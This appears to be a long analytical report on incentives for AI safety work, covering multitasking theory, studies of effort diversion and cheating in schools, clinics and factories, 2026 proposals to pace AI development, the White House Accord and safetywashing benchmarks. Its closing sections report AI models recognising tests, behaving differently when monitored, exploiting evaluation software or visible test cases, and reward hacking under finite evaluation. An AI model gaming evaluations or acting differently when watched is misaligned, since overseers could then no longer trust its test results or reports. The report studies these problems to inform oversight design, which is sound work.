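How much a developer neglects safety depends on how much the market rewards safety. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, identified three commercial reasons for safety research: reputation, regulation and usefulness. For example, training models on human feedback began as a safety technique and also made models better at answering users.

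They then sorted the 80 relevant papers that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published from January 2022 to July 2024. About 39% of the papers were about improving human feedback. None were about safety when many AI systems interact, one of three areas in which the researchers expected commercial incentives to stay weak. Two years later, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. More papers might not have prevented that, and companies do not publish all their research. Still, the pattern suggests that a developer most values the safety work that also improves its product, whereas the example assumes that it values all safety work equally.

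*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models the question mathematically. One company provides a language model, and several competing firms, such as travel agencies with customer-service chatbots, build it into their services. The provider decides how much to spend on safety training and then bargains with each firm over a fee. The firms add safety training of their own and compete for customers. Accidents, such as a chatbot giving unqualified legal advice, cost the firms money and become rarer as safety training accumulates.

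The competing firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes customers from its rivals. If their services are close substitutes (0.8 on the model's scale from 0 to 1), three competitors are enough for their own investment to exceed the level that is best for profits and customers combined.

The provider may invest too little in training, because training helps every firm but the provider receives only part of the benefit through the fees it negotiates. The firms would together be willing to pay for more training, but they don't because each bargains separately. Tsoy also finds that the provider invests more when it charges a subscription than when it charges by the amount of text processed, because charging by the amount discourages use.

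In this model, a required minimum raises safety investment, or leaves it unchanged if companies already exceed the minimum, though a very strict one might drive the provider out of the market. This result depends on the assumptions. According to Tsoy, weak regulation can lower safety investment in a 2025 model by Laufer and colleagues, which has one provider, one firm and a simpler cost function. Another 2025 model, by Jagadeesan and colleagues, instead addresses whether new providers can enter a market that demands sufficiently safe models.

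Tsoy's model supports the idea that a developer has commercial reasons to prevent frequent, visible accidents, but that these reasons are too weak. Signatories can't learn much from it about diversion, because it treats safety as a single quantity, so a company cannot do the measured part and skimp on the rest. The model has only one provider, so developers don't race. It also assumes that extra safety training never makes an AI system less useful and that audits work perfectly, and it excludes catastrophic risks.

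Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, thinks companies can deliberately strengthen the market's rewards for responsible practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he describes asking new recruits who chose Anthropic because of such a practice to explain their choice to the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and says it also works to some extent with customers and the media.

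This rewards safety work without a pact. But recruits can only mention practices they have heard of, so the reward goes to visible safety work and could draw effort away from work they can't see, as paying for evaluations might. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi likes the mechanism but objects that Anthropic also leads the race in capability, which pushes rivals to speed up too. He adds that Anthropic sometimes makes a short-term sacrifice to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't.

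### Limiting the work that competes

Signatories who cannot measure follow-up can't reward it, but they can restrict the work that competes with it, so that developers give up less by doing it. Holmstrom and Milgrom analyse this with an employer who finds it easier to ban an activity than to monitor how much of it employees do. Their example is the office rule against personal phone calls, which is easier to enforce than a rule limiting them to 2% of the day.

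In their model, the agent has one task for the principal, which the principal measures with some error, and private activities that benefit only the agent. The principal chooses the reward *k* for the main task and which private activities to allow. The agent does each permitted activity until another hour of it would be worth less to the agent than *k*. The agent's total hours depend only on *k*, so every hour of private activity comes out of the principal's task. The principal should therefore allow an activity only if, over the hours the agent will spend on it, it is worth more per hour on average than the principal's task (Proposition 3).

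Suppose an hour on the main task is worth $100 and the agent receives $40 of it. He will do side work until the last hour of it brings in only $40. If his side work is worth $120 an hour on average, the principal should allow it, because that is more than the $100 an hour he would produce on the main task. If the average is $70, the principal should ban it, even if the first few hours are worth $200 each. A larger share of the $100 would lead the agent to give up his least valuable side hours, which would raise the average and might bring it above $100. This is why, in the model, an agent with stronger rewards also gets more freedom.

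Holmstrom and Milgrom describe a case with two private activities, one of which is worth more than the other for any given number of hours. The more valuable activity is still the one to ban, because the agent would be tempted to spend too long on it. A similar argument could justify limits on capability work even for people who think it is the most valuable thing a developer does.

Proposition 4 gives the best reward when the principal can also restrict private activities. With *p* for the value of a unit of the main task and *s* for the extra work that the agent does when the reward rises by one unit, it is:

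k = p / (1 + r·σ²·s)

Noise weakens the reward here, as in equation (7), and by Proposition 3 the principal should ban more activities when the reward is weaker. If the measure is noisy enough, the principal should ban some activities that it would allow with a perfect measure of performance. Holmstrom and Milgrom see the rigid rules of bureaucracies as a sensible response to work that is hard to measure.

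Following up on warning signs is among the hardest work to measure, so these results favour limits on capability work over larger payments for safety. They also imply that signatories could relax the limits if they learned to measure follow-up better. However, capability work benefits customers, whereas the private activities in the model benefit only the agent. Outsiders may also be able to check when a large training run starts or how much computing power it uses, so a pact could limit capability work without banning it. The most important difference is that an employer can forbid staff to do certain work, while signatories have only the authority over one another that they agree to grant.

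### The 2026 proposals to pace development

People at AI companies proposed limits of this kind in 2026. In July, 1,171 employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators in every leading company, then coordination among companies in democracies, and finally coordination with authoritarian governments.

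OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made a more specific proposal on 22 November. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*, he wants developers to agree on common limits and not to cross them until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. The limits would be based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text.

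Amodei's second essay, of 30 November, proposed five principles for legislation, including a waiting period of about 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more capable new model to improve the capabilities of the next generation. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day version, during which it will still use such models for security and safety research once it has found them safe for internal use, as Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports.

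The waiting period resembles Holmstrom and Milgrom's ban on phone calls. It forbids one use of the company's new model for a fixed time, and nobody has to measure how much safety work the company does in the meantime. Safety researchers face less competition for the model, so their work becomes easier, whether or not an outsider could count its results.

Pachocki's limits would work differently, because they would lift when developers reach a milestone. The reward would be permission to proceed, which is probably the strongest reward a pact can offer. If the milestone measured everything that matters, the market's demand for capability would become an equally strong incentive for safety. But if it left out part of the work, companies would have a very strong incentive to neglect that part. A plain delay avoids this problem but gives companies less reason to spend the time well.

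Anthropic has meanwhile delayed one part of its capability work, the pretraining of its next model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large dataset. UA.News reports that dozens of engineers who had worked on capabilities have moved to safety, security and monitoring, and that more than 100 other staff are following. This is what we would expect from the example's third column, but Anthropic's managers chose both the delay and the transfers, so the episode doesn't show that a delay imposed from outside would have the same effect. Smaller research projects also continued during the delay, so some capability work could carry on elsewhere in the company.

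### Cost, enforcement and outsiders

The most direct drawback of a limit is that people get useful AI later. Amodei, who hopes that AI will cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, rejects a complete halt partly for this reason. A limit also has commercial costs, although investors seem to have taken Anthropic's delay calmly. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company's shares rose 5% on the day of the announcement. That was one day after a volatile first week of trading, and it is weak evidence of what a 90-day wait would cost every year.

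A limit could also reduce safety work if that work depends on capable models. Amodei argues that a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because models then could not act coherently or deceive people in significant ways, so there was little to study. In the theory's terms, capability work was a complement to safety work at that time, and a cap would have lowered both. He believes today's models already give researchers an almost endless supply of insight. If he is right, the two kinds of work are now mainly substitutes. The case for pacing as an incentive depends most on this assumption, which nobody has tested.

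Any limit also needs a definition of capability work, and Delaney and colleagues note that no clear boundary separates safety research from capabilities research. If a waiting period exempts safety research, a company has a reason to call its work safety research. Training on human feedback would have qualified as either. Perplexity is easier to define, but a company could train a model on practice tasks after pretraining and make it more capable without making it any better at predicting text. Pachocki also didn't say what the first limit should be or when it should apply. Similar gaps also caused problems for arms treaties that limited only what inspectors could count.

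Amodei accepts that some coordination among companies is legally difficult and needs government support. He wants companies to agree on voluntary standards while legislators work, and according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he expects this to go better if embedded evaluators can verify what companies do. Elon Musk, who runs the rival developer xAI, endorsed the call to pace development but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, as Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports. Withholding a model from sale reduces what capability work earns only for as long as the company expects to wait, so it would free fewer people for safety than limiting research would.

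The July statement raised the problem of outsiders when it noted that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called Amodei's plan an attempt to curb China's AI development. He argues that Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the frontier, so a pact between only those two companies would be more useful than it sounds. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) respond to the worry about China by arguing that limits in the United States would slow Chinese companies too, because those companies would have less capable American models to distil (use as teachers for their own) and worse algorithms to steal.

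That reply is plausible as long as Chinese developers are behind and learn from American ones. It is less reassuring about an American company that refuses to sign and hires the engineers its rivals no longer need for capability work. If an outsider builds whatever the signatories don't, the limit loses most of one benefit, because the world gets dangerous capabilities almost as soon as it would have anyway. The signatories' specialists would still have more time to investigate their own models, but the limit would also cost the signatories more, because their customers could leave for the outsider.

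## What happened when measured tasks were rewarded in schools, clinics and factories?

Researchers have studied factory workers, family doctors, nursing homes and teachers to see whether rewarding measured work diverts effort from unrewarded work, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts. The unrewarded work got worse in some settings but not in others. In a few, people raised the measured number without doing the measured work at all, which is a separate problem that requires a different remedy.

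### Where unrewarded work got worse

The most direct test took place in five factories in Fujian, on China's south-eastern coast. Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015), in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, studied 126 workers there who packed clocks and alarm devices or did similar simple jobs. Managers counted what each worker made, but they inspected no more than 5% of the goods and didn't record who had made the faulty ones, so they effectively couldn't tell who worked carefully. For about one working day, each worker could earn a bonus for every unit above an hourly target, set about 24% above normal output. The bonus averaged about 40% of base pay. On another day, the same worker received only a letter encouraging her to work hard. Half the workers got the bonus first. Inspectors secretly checked everything the workers made.

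With the bonus, output per hour was 16.2% higher than with the letter, and the defect rate was 72.4% higher.

The direction of the second result is better established than its size. The average defect rate was 1.2% with the letter and 1.6% with the bonus, a rise of only a third. The larger figure comes from a regression on the logarithm of the defect rate. About a quarter of the hourly observations had no defects, and zero has no logarithm, so the researchers added a tiny number to every observation. If six in every hundred worker-hours went from no defects to a 1% defect rate and nothing else changed, the estimated rise would be about 70%. Hong and colleagues report that quality still falls if they change the tiny number or use the plain defect rate.

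They also found that output rose even after subtracting the defects. Whether the bonus was a good idea therefore depends on what a defect costs. A defective clock costs the factory about the value of one clock, but an alarm that fails during a burglary costs its owner far more than the value of the alarm. In equation (7), B₂ is small for the clock and large for the alarm.

Family doctors in the United Kingdom were offered a larger and longer-lasting reward. From 2004, the Quality and Outcomes Framework made up to 25% of their income, or about £31,000 per doctor, depend on publicly reported targets, such as the share of diabetic patients with a recent blood pressure reading. The scheme had 146 indicators, partly to stop doctors from concentrating on too few things.

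Doran, Kontopantelis and colleagues, in *Effect of financial incentives on incentivised and non-incentivised clinical activities* (2011), used the records of 653,500 patients at 148 English practices to follow 23 activities that earned money and 19 that didn't. They projected the trend from the three years up to spring 2003 and measured how far practices later departed from it. The table gives the difference in percentage points:

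| Kind of care | First year of payment | Third year |
|---|---|---|
| Paid tests and measurements | +14.5 | +3.9 |
| Paid prescribing | +4.3 | +2.9 |
| Unpaid tests and measurements | +0.3 | −5.6 |
| Unpaid prescribing | −0.9 | −1.7 |

In the first year, changes in the care that the scheme did not pay for were too small to distinguish from chance. By the third year, both kinds of unpaid care had fallen significantly below trend, and Doran and colleagues concluded that the scheme had probably harmed this care slightly.

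That conclusion depends on the projected trends, some of which were very steep. Among patients with high blood pressure, the share with a blood glucose test on record rose from 25% to 46% in the two years before the scheme was announced. If that trend had continued, the share would have reached 91% by the third year of payment. It reached 78%, so doctors were doing far more of this unpaid work than before, though less than projected. Six of the 23 paid activities also finished below their trends. A shift of effort towards paid work can't easily explain that, so some of the trends were probably too steep to last.

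Every practice in the country joined at once, which left no control group. In a reply to critics, Doran and colleagues (2011) agreed that a trial would have been preferable. They had checked their method by using the first two years to predict the third, and found only small errors. Some diversion seems likely, but it could easily be smaller than the estimated 5.6 points.

Publishing scores can have a similar effect without any payment. The US Nursing Home Quality Initiative required public reporting on selected aspects of care. *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality* (Lu, 2012) found that scores then improved on the reported aspects and worsened on the unreported ones, while customers began to respond to the reported scores. Lu found no evidence that homes had cut staff or other resources devoted to quality, so they appear to have redirected those resources.

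In *How Do Nonprofits Respond to Quality Disclosure?*, Lu found that nonprofit nursing homes responded as much as for-profit ones, and in the same two directions, even though one might expect a charity to protect unscored care.

### Where unrewarded work held up

A randomised trial of teacher pay in western Kenya found no such fall. Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010), in *Teacher Incentives*, studied 100 struggling primary schools. An aid organisation had chosen half of them at random for a prize scheme, in which teachers could win a suit, a tea set or bed linen, worth 21% to 43% of a month's salary, if their school did well in district exams. In the second year, pupils in the prize schools scored 0.22 standard deviations higher on the formula that decided the prizes, roughly the gap between the 50th and 59th percentiles.

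The organisation also set its own exams, which did not count towards the prizes. In the second year, pupils in the prize schools did about as well on these as pupils elsewhere. Teachers still missed about a fifth of school days and set as much homework as before. But schools ran more test-preparation sessions, which Kenyan teachers usually hold in the evenings, at weekends and in the holidays. The gains on the prize formula disappeared once the prizes stopped.

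Muralidharan and Sundararaman's trial in India gave a better result. Hong and colleagues, reviewing earlier research, report that paying teachers for performance raised pupils' results on the rewarded measures without worsening the unrewarded ones. This is evidence against the fear that bonuses for test scores make teachers neglect the rest of their job.

However, researchers can detect a fall only in work they can measure. The Kenyan team could compare one set of exams with another and count absences and homework. But opponents of paying teachers by test scores worried about curiosity and creative thinking, which an extra exam barely measures. Such studies are therefore biased towards finding no harm, because the work researchers can measure is often work the employer could have measured too.

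Several workplace experiments also found that rewarding quantity did not reduce quality. The most useful comparison is Hossain and List's earlier experiment at one of the factories in the Fujian study. They paid workers a bonus for quantity on tasks whose quality managers could observe, and quality didn't fall. In a study of windscreen fitters that Hong and colleagues describe, workers on a piece rate had to replace any faulty windscreen at their own cost.

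Chetty, Saez and Sandor found the same contrast among academics. They paid referees of an economics journal to submit reports by a deadline, and the reports came in much faster. The quality of the referees' recommendations to the editor, who knew their names, did not change, but their anonymous reports to the authors became slightly shorter.

Hong and colleagues conclude that agents protect unrewarded work when others can see it, because they expect to deal with those people again. A critic could object that this makes the theory hard to refute, since its defenders can always claim that somebody was watching. The comparison within the same factory partly answers this objection, because quality fell there only when managers could not see it.

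Visibility also doesn't explain every result. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues found that workers on a piece rate did better work than workers on a flat wage, and Hossain and Li found that workers responded to a generous piece rate by improving quality, even though the improvement earned them nothing. Such gratitude may matter between a worker and an employer, but it is a weak basis for an agreement among companies that compete for the same customers.

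### When the number rises without the work

Diversion means that the agent does the measured work by taking effort from something else. The Fujian workers, for example, did produce more clocks. Falsification means that the agent raises the measure without doing the work, as when a teacher corrects pupils' answer sheets after an exam.

In *Rotten Apples* (2003), Jacob and Levitt looked for cheating by teachers in Chicago, using every answer that pupils in grades three to seven gave on a standard multiple-choice test between 1993 and 2000. They searched for classes whose scores jumped in one year and then stalled or fell, and whose pupils gave improbably similar answers. In one suspect class, scores rose by 1.7 years' worth of progress in one year and fell the next. Jacob and Levitt estimate that teachers or administrators cheated seriously in at least 4% to 5% of classrooms each year.

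Chicago's school officials then let them retest some classes under controlled conditions. Scores fell sharply in the suspect classes but held up in the others.

The true rate of cheating is probably higher, because the method misses most moderate cheating. Jacob and Levitt altered real answer sheets to simulate a teacher correcting three answers for a quarter of the class, and their method detected this 4% of the time. When the simulated teacher corrected six answers for half the class, the method still detected fewer than 60% of cases. It wrongly flagged only about 2% of simulated classes with large, genuine gains.

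Cheating also responded to incentives. In 1996, new leadership made the tests matter much more, particularly for low-achieving pupils, and cheating rose sharply in low-achieving classes but not in others. It was rarer where it was harder, as in classrooms that combined two grades and so sat two different exams, and where there was less to gain, as in classes with many pupils whose scores did not count. Jacob and Levitt describe the changes that produced these responses as relatively minor.

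Nursing homes may have falsified their reports too. *Under pressure* (2019), a study of the industry's self-reporting, found scant evidence that insufficient or ineffective hiring explained why some care had not improved. It called false reporting a strong possibility but had no direct evidence of it. False reports could account for some of the improvement in published scores, but they would not by themselves explain Lu's finding that unpublished scores got worse.

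The English and Kenyan schemes both rewarded easy ways to raise a number that fell between honest work and forgery. Five of the six largest gains among English doctors were in recording whether patients smoked. By the end of the first year, practices were 37.7 points above trend in recording this for stroke patients. Doran and colleagues point out that some practices may already have been asking their patients without writing down the answer.

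In Kenya, the prize formula gave pupils who missed a multiple-choice exam a score of 15, when guessing would probably have earned 25. This penalty was meant to discourage schools from pushing out weak pupils. Teachers responded by getting more of their pupils to sit the exam, which accounted for about two-thirds of the gain in formula scores. Only a third came from better exam results, and the dropout rate did not change.

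Teachers' accounts did not help detect any of this. Three-quarters of those interviewed in the Kenyan prize schools said they had set more homework because of the scheme, but their pupils' reports of homework were no different from those in other schools.

An audit can catch falsification but not diversion, and stricter audits might increase diversion. A teacher who can no longer alter answer sheets has to raise scores by drilling pupils, which takes time from other lessons. Jacob and Levitt cite earlier research that documented shifts away from untested subjects under such schemes, so falsification and diversion can occur together.

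### Why the results differ

Whether tasks compete depends on the resources they use. Six of the unpaid activities in the English study involved avoiding a prescription that counts as poor care, such as a beta blocker for a patient with asthma. This takes little time in a consultation, and only one of the six fell significantly below its trend, by 0.3 points. Treating osteoporosis, which requires finding the patient and starting a medicine, finished 12.8 points below trend. Kenyan teachers could run test-preparation sessions outside school hours, so the sessions did not displace lessons.

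Some paid work also helped unpaid work. Doran and colleagues cite research on small groups of English patients that found a benefit in the scheme's first year for unpaid care of the conditions it covered, but none for other conditions. A plausible reason is that a doctor who has called in a diabetic patient for a paid test can easily do an unpaid one at the same visit, whereas patients with other conditions were not called in for paid tests. For AI developers, this suggests that evaluations will help them follow up warning signs most when both tasks involve the same model and the same records.

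In England, care that the scheme didn't reward kept up with its trend in the first year but had fallen behind by the third. This gives some reason to doubt that measured and unmeasured safety work will become complements over several years. One explanation is that practices could at first raise their scores by recording what they already did, and only later had to spend more time on the rewarded care. Developers could likewise publish evaluations they already run. A pact that rewards evaluations could then look harmless in its first year and start to displace other work only when companies have to produce new ones.

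The trend figures are also consistent with doctors diverting no effort from unpaid care, if that care was approaching its own natural limit. Growth in paid care slowed after the first year, when most practices had already reached the level that earned the maximum payment.

The agents also differed in how much unrewarded work they did to begin with. The Fujian workers had a defect rate of only 0.9% before any letter or bonus, so they had plenty of room to become less careful. Teachers in rural Kenya were absent so often that they had much less unrewarded work to cut back. The Kenyan scheme resembles the row of the worked example in which the developer places no value on unmeasured work.

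In Fujian, the bonus's effects depended heavily on how workers were already paid. Among workers on an hourly wage, the bonus raised output by 29.0% and the defect rate by 97.0%, relative to the letter. Among workers already on a piece rate, output rose by 3.7% and the change in defects was not statistically significant. Hong and colleagues report the same split in the version they published in 2018.

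The basic model does not predict this. With the quadratic costs of the worked example, an extra reward shifts the same amount of effort however much the agent already earns per unit. Hong and colleagues also assumed that each extra unit gets harder at an increasing rate, so someone who already works fast has little effort left to shift. The comparison is weaker than the rest of the experiment because the factories chose how to pay their workers and the two groups did different jobs.

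If the pattern is real, the first reward for a task has the largest effects, both good and bad. Customers and investors already pay AI developers heavily for capability, but nobody pays them for each evaluation they publish. In that respect they are more like the hourly workers than those on piece rates.

Larger rewards did not always harm quality more. The Kenyan prizes were worth at most about 4% of a year's salary, and the English payments up to 25% of a doctor's income. The Fujian bonus was about 40% of pay but lasted only one day. Quality fell within hours in Fujian, while three years of much larger payments in England had at most a modest effect on it. English doctors had professional standards and patients who would come back, whereas the Fujian workers believed that nobody would trace a faulty clock to them.

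A small reward doesn't prevent gaming if gaming is easy enough. The Kenyan prizes were modest, and teachers still found the quickest way to raise scores.

People may respond to a reward partly because of the attention that comes with it. In Fujian, the encouraging letter alone raised output by about 9%, and the regressions show no rise in defects. A 2013 working paper by Hong and colleagues estimated that the bonus raised output by 25.6% compared with the period before any letter, and by 16.2% compared with the letter. The letter raised output only among hourly workers, and Hong and colleagues observed its effect for one day. Companies that receive many letters about safety might respond less.

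### Which settings resemble a few large AI companies?

None of these studies examined a small group of billion-dollar firms. The Fujian experiment is the cleanest test of the theory, but in most other respects it is the least like a pact. Its subjects were individuals who did simple tasks for a day and had no reason to think that careless work would be traced to them. AI developers expect to deal with one another, governments and journalists for years, and a serious accident would be publicly linked to the company responsible.

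But careful follow-up of warning signs does resemble the part of the Fujian workers' quality that managers couldn't see. Scrutiny protects only work that others can see, as when journal referees shortened the reports that did not carry their names. Outsiders watch what AI companies release and publish, but they rarely see how the companies follow up warning signs. Amodei's proposal to place outside evaluators inside every leading company could change that, which would make follow-up somewhat more like the factory tasks whose quality managers could observe. Hong and colleagues similarly advise employers who can't pay for every part of a job to observe the unrewarded parts and perhaps publish what they find.

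Nursing homes are closer to AI developers because they are organisations that compete for customers, and their reward was a public score. Lu's finding that homes redirected resources without cutting the total would be worrying if it held for companies that share a small pool of specialists. Her result for nonprofits also weakens the argument that a company with a public mission will look after unscored work regardless of the incentives. However, there are many nursing homes, and each attracts far less attention than OpenAI or Anthropic.

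Like AI developers, English medical practices are organisations of skilled professionals with a long-term relationship to whoever pays them. They also had large sums at stake and considerable discretion. Doctors could exclude patients they judged unsuitable for a target, and in 2005–6 they excluded an average of 13% from treatment and prescribing targets. A developer has similar freedom when it chooses which version of a model to evaluate.

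AI companies run many of the evaluations on their own models and write up the results. The closest parallel is in Chicago, where school staff had the tests for a week or two beforehand and erased stray marks from the answer sheets before sending them back. AI companies have larger staffs who might report wrongdoing and more to lose from a scandal, but they also have far more to gain from a good result than a teacher did.

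The Kenyan schools are a poor guide to AI developers because their teachers had secure jobs and did little unrewarded work, while large developers do at least some. The Indian trial may be more encouraging, but it also involved teachers, whose classroom skills can help in several subjects at once.

Diversion would also be much harder to detect among so few developers. Doran and colleagues could notice a shortfall of a few points because patient records from 148 practices had covered unrewarded care since 2000. With five or six companies and no shared record of how they follow up warning signs, signatories could not tell a fall caused by the pact from ordinary variation. They would at least need to start keeping such a record before the first payment.

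## Do the safety measures that AI developers can verify track safety?

On 29 September 2026, executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, an agreement about safety work. It includes no payments or penalties. Outsiders could easily check most of its first milestones, but it is much harder to tell whether meeting them makes AI safer. Most other measures that a stronger pact might use have the same problem.

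### What the White House Accord counts

Mascellino lists the Accord's four layers. Company staff monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, paying particular attention to hacking and to biological and chemical threats. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. An independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure the problems get fixed.

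The document imposes no penalties and names no federal agency to supervise the companies, according to an analysis on the legal commentary site Mondaq. Trump called it "morally binding", Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. A company that broke such a public promise might still lose standing with customers and officials, so the incentive to comply is reputational.

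On 3 December, the administration and the companies agreed on dates, which CNA reports:

| Commitment | Date | What would prove it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announce a process for internal controls | 31 December 2026 | The announcement | Whether the controls catch anything |
| Form an internal team | 31 December 2026 | A list of staff and duties | Whether managers listen to the team |
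| Hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 | A signed contract | What the auditor may see and test |
| Have minimum internal standards in place | 31 January 2027 | A written document | How high the minimum is |
| Hold a board committee meeting to review compliance | 31 January 2027 | Minutes | What the committee does about bad news |

The last commitment is weaker than the others, because the companies only "will aim to" hold the meeting by then.

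Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that two companies could meet the auditing commitment with assessments of very different rigour. She describes a firm that agrees to a narrow scope, tests controls it helped the developer design, and issues a favourable report. The developer would still meet the December deadline, as would a rival that hired a demanding, independent auditor. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits, so she has an interest in stricter rules. But Mondaq's analysis also notes that the Accord sets no auditor qualifications, independence standards or testing methods, and does not require results to be published. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the Accord establishes no common auditor.

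The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards that may fill some of these gaps. Some companies may also do more than the milestones require. OpenAI has signed agreements with four outside evaluators and promised them "deep access", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

In the theory's terms, the milestones are fixed obligations set very low. A large company can meet them with few resources, so they will probably displace little other work. That could change if meeting them brought a large reward. The Accord says it may make sense to turn its steps into law, and a law could make permission to release a model depend on them. Lawmakers would then need measures that rise when, and only when, AI gets safer.

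### Benchmark scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Anyone with access to the model can rerun it, so a company can easily prove its score. But a higher score may mean only that the model is more capable.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested this possibility in *Safetywashing*. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen capability benchmarks, such as school mathematics and medical questions. They then found the single dimension along which the models differed most, which accounted for about 71% of the variation, and used each model's position on it as its capability score.

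Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means more capable models tend to do worse on safety. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5%, and the researchers called anything below 40% low.

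| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages, for research on supervising AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating people alike whatever their age, gender or race | 33.2% |
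| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the answer the user prefers | −66.8% |

Ren and colleagues use "safetywashing" to mean presenting capability gains as safety gains. A developer could do this with the first four benchmarks just by training a larger model.

A pact that paid for such scores could reduce safety work by subsidising the capability work that competes with it. In the earlier example with three tasks, capability work pays the developer 5 per unit. Suppose the signatories offer 1 for each point on a safety benchmark, and the score rises by one point with each unit of capability work and with nothing else. Capability work now pays 6 per unit, so the developer does 5 units of it instead of 3.5 and cuts each kind of safety work from 1.5 units to 1. Joint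 surplus falls from 28.25 to 23.

Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Some calibration metrics track accuracy itself much more closely than others. Ren and colleagues found that, across language models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while root mean squared calibration error had a correlation of only 20.1%. A company free to choose its metric could use the Brier score and report better calibration whenever its model got more answers right.

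Developers also use benchmarks in ways their creators did not intend. The bias benchmark BBQ includes unambiguous questions for comparison with its ambiguous ones, and scores on the unambiguous questions had a 76.8% correlation with capability. Ren and colleagues report that Google DeepMind nevertheless cited the unambiguous questions as a safety metric.

Ren and colleagues stress that a low correlation with capability doesn't make a benchmark good, since the test may be unrelated to safety too. Safety work may affect a model's score even if scores and capability are highly correlated across companies' models. For instance, the Brier score can be a fair way to compare calibration methods on the same model. A pact could try to reward only the part of a score that capability doesn't predict, but a developer might then have a reason to understate its model's capability.

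The models in the study, such as Llama-3 70B, are also far weaker than those that companies sell in 2026. More recent evidence points to other weaknesses of benchmarks. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) reviewed 373 studies published since 2018. One of these examined 60 widely used benchmarks and found that 29 were highly saturated, meaning that the best models' scores were so close that small differences meant little. New benchmarks were only somewhat better, with 42.9% of those less than two years old highly saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old.

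Another review in their survey covered 445 articles about benchmarks, of which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Neither finding updates the 2024 correlations, but if the gap between two developers' scores is mostly chance, the signatories have a reason to weaken any reward based on that gap.

A model's score can also rise because benchmark questions ended up in its training data, by accident or otherwise, and it repeats answers it has already seen. Ulurmak and Kurban report that some newer benchmarks use recent material to limit this.

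### Evaluations completed

An auditor can confirm from logs that a company ran an evaluation, but not that anyone looked at what happened, as Anthropic discovered when it eventually read the transcripts of its hacking exercises. A company that earns credit for each run can also choose tests that are cheap or that it expects its model to pass.

The model may also recognise that it is being tested. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from evaluations and others from real use, and asked them to tell which were which. Given one evaluation and one real conversation, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the evaluation as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. Newer models may well do better.

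Recognising a test matters for safety only if the model then behaves differently. Ulurmak and Kurban describe experiments that compare how a model behaves when it has reason to think somebody is monitoring it and when it doesn't. They warn that any claim about test awareness needs explicit conditions, a clear denominator and a stated scoring procedure.

Ulurmak and Kurban also cite a report by METR, a research organisation that evaluates advanced models, on models that exploited the evaluation's software or its visible test cases instead of doing the task. They treat these as examples, not as estimates of how often this happens. The model that wrote notes to an imagined reviewer during Anthropic's training is another such example.

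These examples make the number of evaluations a doubtful basis for a large reward. Realistic tests are harder for a model to recognise as tests, but they probably take longer to build, and a developer paid per test gains nothing from the extra effort. If the reward depends on passing, the developer gains from tests that its model recognises and behaves well on. Signatories could compare behaviour in tests with behaviour in real use, but outsiders would need access to customers' conversations or the company's internal logs to do so.

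### When the AI model is the agent

Developers train their models by scoring them, so a similar problem arises between developer and model. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, treat the AI model as the agent, as Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield did, and work out the mathematics.

In their set-up, a model's work has several qualities that matter, and the designer's evaluation covers only some of them. The model has a limited amount of effort, such as computation, to divide among them. Its behaviour follows the evaluation to a degree λ and the designer's real aims to a degree 1 − λ, where λ lies between 0 and 1. If *w* is the true importance of a quality and *r* is the weight it has in the evaluation, the model acts as if the quality had this weight:

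λr + (1 − λ)w if the evaluation covers it, and (1 − λ)w if it does not

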